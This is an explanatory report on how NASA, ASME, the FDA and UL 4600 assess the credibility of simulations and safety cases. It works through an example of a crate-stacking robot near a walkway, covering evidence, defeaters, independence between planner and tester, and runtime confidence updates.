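NASA depends on simulation more than most industries do because it often builds only one spacecraft of a given design and can rarely test it in the environment where it will operate. Its modelling standard covers every type of model. A programme has to follow the standard only if the programme's own directives require it, but NASA strongly recommends it for critical decisions.

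The effort a simulation requires depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause and how much the decision relies on the simulation. NASA's sample matrix combines these two factors. "Full" means the model is a clear candidate for meeting every requirement in the standard, "discretion" means managers decide together with NASA's technical authority, and "none" means there is no critical reason to apply the standard.

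| Role of the simulation in the decision | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Significant harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only source of information | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Main source | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Equal to other sources | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Limited support | None | None | Discretion | Discretion |
| Minimal support | None | None | None | Discretion |

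Death and permanent disability count as catastrophic. Real tests reduce the burden of proof on the simulator because the decision depends less on it, but they never remove that burden entirely when somebody could die.

NASA grades each kind of evidence from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Engineers first have to show that the code is correct. They test its parts separately and together, and check that approximations in the calculation don't distort the result. In a toppling simulation, they could halve the time step and see whether the same crates still fall. Three other factors bear directly on whether the result applies to the real machine:

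| Level | Validation | Match with earlier uses | Uncertainty in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Matches the real system in its operating environment, over its full range | Nearly identical, and within the validated range | Statistical analysis that includes all known sources |
| 3 | Matches the real system in a representative environment | Minor differences | Numerical estimate that includes all known sources |
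| 2 | Matches a similar system on some important outputs | Moderate differences | Numerical estimates for most sources |
| 1 | The model's concept suits the problem | Substantial differences, or first use | Sources listed and described in words |

NASA advises against combining the levels into one score. Flawless code can't make up for a wrong friction value, but an average could hide the problem.

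The system has two weaknesses as a safeguard. First, many of NASA's requirements are to record something, and under the standard, such a requirement doesn't make the recorded activity itself compulsory. A project could use a poorly validated model and still comply, as long as it reported the weakness. Second, although the report helps the people who make the decision, they have to be willing to act on it.

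The minimum test for a match is also lenient, because the uncertainty ranges around the simulated and measured averages only have to overlap. Suppose a simulator predicts that a loaded arm needs 40 centimetres to stop, give or take 15, and tests measure 65, give or take 15. The ranges overlap between 50 and 55 centimetres, even though the real arm travels 25 centimetres further than predicted on average. A simulator with a wider uncertainty range would pass more easily. NASA tells each project to set its own validation criteria, and for a safety distance these should be much stricter than overlap.

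NASA's (2026) handbook on applying the standard extends this approach to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. NASA advises developers to test such a model on data independent of its training data, and to train it on abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It also warns that training data can be "too clean", which leaves a model unable to cope with noisy measurements. Outsiders may be unable to check any of this if the developer publishes the model but not the training data.

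### Simulation in medical device applications

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, a standard for simulations of medical devices. The 2018 edition is still current. Like NASA's matrix, the standard requires more credibility as people rely more on the model and as the consequences of a wrong decision grow.

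ASME (2026), which now calls the standard VVUQ 40, also gives a worked example about a tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee. Engineers simulate a standard fatigue test to find which size of tray is most likely to fail, then test that size physically. The physical test reduces reliance on the simulation but doesn't remove it, because if the simulation gives the wrong size, a stronger tray may pass the test while the weakest goes untested.

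The FDA builds on V&V 40 in its own guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, divides its nine steps into three stages:

1. **Define the use and its risk.** The manufacturer states a question about the real world, explains how the model will help to answer it, and assesses the harm that a wrong answer could cause. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.
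2. **Plan the evidence.** The manufacturer chooses what to test and how rigorously, then explains in advance why the expected results would be enough.
3. **Carry out the plan.** The manufacturer collects the evidence, judges whether it is adequate and reports on it separately from the simulation's results.

The manufacturer defines increasing levels of rigour and chooses a target level based on the model's risk. For bench tests, the lowest level might be testing a single sample, the next testing several, and the highest testing enough to draw a statistical conclusion.

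Pathmanathan lists eight kinds of evidence, including correct code, numerical accuracy, and comparisons with bench tests, living subjects and populations. Another is calibration, in which developers adjust a model until it matches some data. Calibration is weaker evidence than validation on data not used in the tuning.

V&V 40 implicitly relies on engineers being able to compare a model with well-controlled bench tests. The FDA allows a wider range of evidence, which suits models of the body better because engineers can't bench-test a patient's heart. But the FDA doesn't prescribe how much credibility a model needs, so manufacturers and reviewers still have to judge each case.

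The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, like the equations in the insulin simulator. It excludes models that learn only from data, and in a mixed model it covers only the mechanistic parts. A patient simulator trained only on hospital records would not be covered, even though its errors are harder to find.

### UL 4600 and evidence that can expire

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the complete safety case, not just the simulator. Herd and Heinemann (2026) write in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that, under the standard, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and objective data support the evidence. A developer who uses a large set of simulated drives as evidence would therefore also need data showing that the simulated vehicles, sensors and pedestrians behave like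 real ones in the ways that matter.

UL 4600 also provides for checking claims after release. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, it counts as evidence that the claim is false. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Others give earlier warning, which is much more useful when an action is irreversible. One example is a rise in the number of objects that a camera system identifies with low confidence.

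### A robot that stacks heavy crates near people

Suppose that a robot arm stacks crates on pallets beside a walkway. Before each placement, it simulates the result and rejects any position where the crate would topple. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the top claim identify the system's version, tools, tasks, setting and acceptable risk. The claim might be:

> At packing station 3, the robot with software version 4.2 and gripper B stacks closed crates of 10 to 40 kilograms on level pallets. A crate falls on somebody in fewer than one in 100 million placements.

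At 1,000 placements a day, that limit would allow one such accident in about 270 years. The argument that the limit is met rests on two smaller claims, that crates rarely topple and that people are rarely in the way when one does. The engineers have three pieces of evidence.

- **Rollouts:** in 50,000 simulated placements with varied weights and friction, five crates topple, or one in 10,000.
- **Paired real trials:** the engineers repeat 300 of those placements with real crates and nobody nearby. None topples.
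- **An independent stop:** a laser scanner, separate from the planner, triggers a protective stop if anybody enters the area where a crate could land. Tests and reliability data indicate that the robot carries on with somebody there in at most one placement in 10,000.

If a crate toppling and a person going undetected are independent events, multiplying their rates gives one accident in 100 million placements, which only just meets the target. But the toppling rate comes from the simulator. With no failures in 300 real trials, the engineers can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one crate in 100 topples. At that rate, accidents could be as frequent as one in a million placements, or about one every three years. The top claim therefore relies on the simulator for a toppling rate a hundred times lower than the real trials can confirm.

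The engineers could close this gap by running the robot behind a temporary fence for a month. If it made 30,000 placements and no crate toppled, the real trials alone would support a rate below one in 10,000. Simulation would still have helped the engineers remove bad placements before the trial and test conditions that might not arise in a month, such as a wet crate.

They also need to record how each trial succeeded. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates safe successes from unsafe ones. If a crate swings over the walkway and then lands exactly in place, counting the trial only as a success would hide the danger.

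A reviewer might raise four defeaters:

| The claim holds unless ... | Response | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| a crate's contents have shifted to one side | Measure the balance as the arm lifts the crate, and put it down if it differs too much from the simulated one | Contents may shift again after the check |
| the planner chooses positions where the simulator is wrong | Select some real trials from the positions that the planner rates best, and check stability with a separate calculation | Both methods may use the same wrong friction value |
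| the stop makes the robot drop its load | Test stops at the highest speed and weight, with a gripper that holds on without power | The gripper's pads wear down |
| a worker reaches in to steady a crate | Extend the scanner's field around the pallet, and require a check before the robot restarts | The crate may fall after the robot has stopped |

The fourth defeater also casts doubt on the calculation. A worker is most likely to reach in when a crate is already unstable, so toppling and the presence of a person are not independent. Suppose somebody reaches past the scanner's field to steady a crate once in 100,000 placements, and one in ten of those crates falls. These falls alone would cause one accident in a million placements, a hundred times the target. Simulating more placements without workers would not reveal the problem.

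### When a planner and a tester share a world model

A second check protects people only if it catches errors that the first one misses. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=P(\text{planner wrong})\times P(\text{tester wrong}\mid\text{planner wrong})$$

The last term is the probability that the tester is wrong when the planner is wrong. Suppose a learned planner wrongly judges 20 of its 1,000 daily placements to be stable. If a tester misses 5 percent of unstable placements and its errors are unrelated to the planner's, it would let one of the 20 through on average. A tester that judged the same positions with the planner's own world model would let all 20 through.

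Such a test can still find faults outside the world model. For example, it could reveal that the planning software ignores a collision that its own model predicts. But a safety case can't cite the test as independent evidence that the model is right, because that would be circular reasoning, one of the fallacies that Gohar and colleagues list.

Two separate models can still share errors, as the predictors in the slippery-floor test did after learning from the same recordings. One model may also be a faster imitation of the other, in which case, according to NASA's handbook, it has all the original's assumptions and limitations plus some of its own. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives other examples of dependence, including shared calibration, communication and power.

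A tester's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it catches the planner's errors, so engineers need to try it on real cases the planner got wrong. If it caught 15 out of 20 such cases, it would let through about five of the robot's 20 daily errors rather than one. Collecting those cases takes real trials, and 20 cases would give only a rough estimate.

### Updating confidence while the robot works

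Most safety cases rest on tests carried out before release. Herd and Heinemann propose a way to adjust the confidence in a claim as new observations arrive. They describe confidence with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty due to a lack of evidence. With $r$ observations in favour and $s$ against, these are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

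The 2, their usual setting, determines how much evidence it takes to reduce uncertainty. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With ten observations in favour and none against, belief is 0.83 and uncertainty is 0.17.

For the crate-stacking robot, an observation could be a comparison between a predicted and a measured result. It would count in favour if the crate came to rest within 2 centimetres of the simulated position, and against if it did not. The software would group the observations into windows of ten and update the claim after each window in two steps:

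1. It adds the new observations to the earlier ones. This raises belief slowly when predictions are accurate.
2. If any observation counted against the claim, it moves some belief to disbelief as an immediate penalty.

Suppose the claim starts with 98 accurate predictions and no bad ones, which gives a belief of 0.98. The next window has ten predictions, one of them bad. Adding these to the record reduces belief only to 0.97. If the penalty then moves a share of belief to disbelief, and that share equals the window's disbelief of 1/12, belief falls to 0.89. It would then take about 290 accurate predictions in a row to return to 0.97.

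Herd and Heinemann depart from ordinary probability here because they want a violation to affect the number promptly, so the number is a signal for managers rather than a probability of harm. It can also rise despite a bad prediction when there is little earlier evidence. With the penalty in this example, a claim that began with only two accurate predictions would rise from 0.50 to 0.72 after the same window.

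One demonstration of the method used software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before release, the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In a driving simulator, a frame counted against the claim if the software missed at least half of the nearby cones. When the software missed several cones that were probably hidden from view, belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered.

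The demonstration was easier than real use because the simulator supplied the true position of every cone. A crate-stacking robot has an advantage in real use because it can measure where each crate ended up. But success needs to be defined carefully. In Herd and Heinemann's procedure, a frame with no cones nearby counts as a success, so driving along an empty road would increase confidence in cone detection. Likewise, thousands of easy placements could hide growing errors with heavy crates unless engineers tracked the heavy crates separately.

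The method also assumes the windows are independent. Consecutive images of the same road are nearly the same observation, so counting each one separately makes uncertainty fall too quickly. Herd and Heinemann leave this problem for future work.

Each update comes after the placements it is based on, so the thresholds have to respond to small, harmless errors, such as a crate that lands 3 centimetres off target but stays upright. Engineers should also decide beforehand what the robot will do when confidence falls, such as slow down, refuse heavy crates or wait for an inspection.

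### Changes that void earlier evidence

Monitoring may take hundreds of placements to reveal the effects of a change, so engineers should withdraw the affected evidence before the robot restarts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software versions, camera positions, tools, loads and network conditions among the details that can materially change a result. For the crate-stacking robot, the main cases might be:

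| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Another packing station | Floor slope, scanner coverage and where people walk | Site risk assessment, scanner tests and a sample of real placements |
| Heavier crates or new packaging | Rollouts, paired trials and loaded stops | All three, with the new crates |
| New gripper | How crates are held and released, including during a stop | Paired trials and loaded stops |
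| Retrained planner | Which placements the robot chooses | Rollouts and paired trials |
| Updated simulator | Rollouts and their comparison with reality | New rollouts of the paired placements |
| New scanner software | Reliability of the independent stop | Scanner and stopping tests |

Some evidence can remain valid after a change to the planner or simulator. If a retrained planner keeps to the same speed and weight limits, earlier tests of stopping with a load can still apply. A simulator update doesn't change the measurements of real crates from paired trials, so engineers can compare them with the new simulator's predictions, unless they used the same measurements to tune it.

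Discarding all the evidence after every software update would be safer in principle, but it could lead an operator to postpone security fixes. Recording which evidence depends on which version avoids much of this problem. Such records are harder to keep when a supplier controls part of the system. Lee and colleagues note that outside companies may update a product's AI models without notice. A buyer can require advance notice, or keep using a fixed version until the new one has passed the tests.

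Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Gripper pads wear smooth, and more people use the walkway during a busy season. A safety case needs limits for these changes too, such as a maximum number of lifts before an engineer replaces the pads.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineering researcher at MIT, objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook contrary evidence or explain it away. She would rather engineers search for ways the system could become dangerous. Simulation makes the problem worse, because a team can easily run many scenarios and report those that support its claim.

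Researchers who work on defeaters accept much of this. Gohar and colleagues say that defects in safety cases can lead to overconfidence, and that several aviation incidents have been linked in part to them. They propose making the search for objections part of the safety case. They quote the computer scientist John Rushby and co-authors, who suggest that a systematic search for defeaters may "counteract the influence of confirmation bias".

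The search can suffer from the same bias, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge. A team that wants to finish may list only objections that it can easily answer. Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, which reviewers can use as a checklist of objections that the team might have avoided. But they built it from only six safety arguments in ten papers, including some of their own work, so it may miss hazards that nobody has yet written about.

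*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of who raised each objection, which version of the system it concerned, how serious it was, how the team responded and what risk remains. The team also keeps records of the objections it rejected, so a later reviewer can judge its reasons. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested them with other users. Neither of their papers shows that looking for objections reduces accidents.

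Independent review addresses the bias more directly, because the reviewers have less reason to want approval. At NASA's highest level of technical review, independent experts reproduce the validation results. NASA's standard doesn't require such reviews, but it requires projects to record the results of any that are done.

For the crate-stacking robot, a company could ask reviewers to argue that the robot is unsafe, and let them use the simulator to find the most doubtful placements. The reviewers could then choose some of the real trials. This would bring the safety case closer to the search for hazards that Leveson recommends. The engineers should analyse the chosen trials separately from the 300 random ones, because including placements selected for being doubtful would make the robot's average failure rate look too high.
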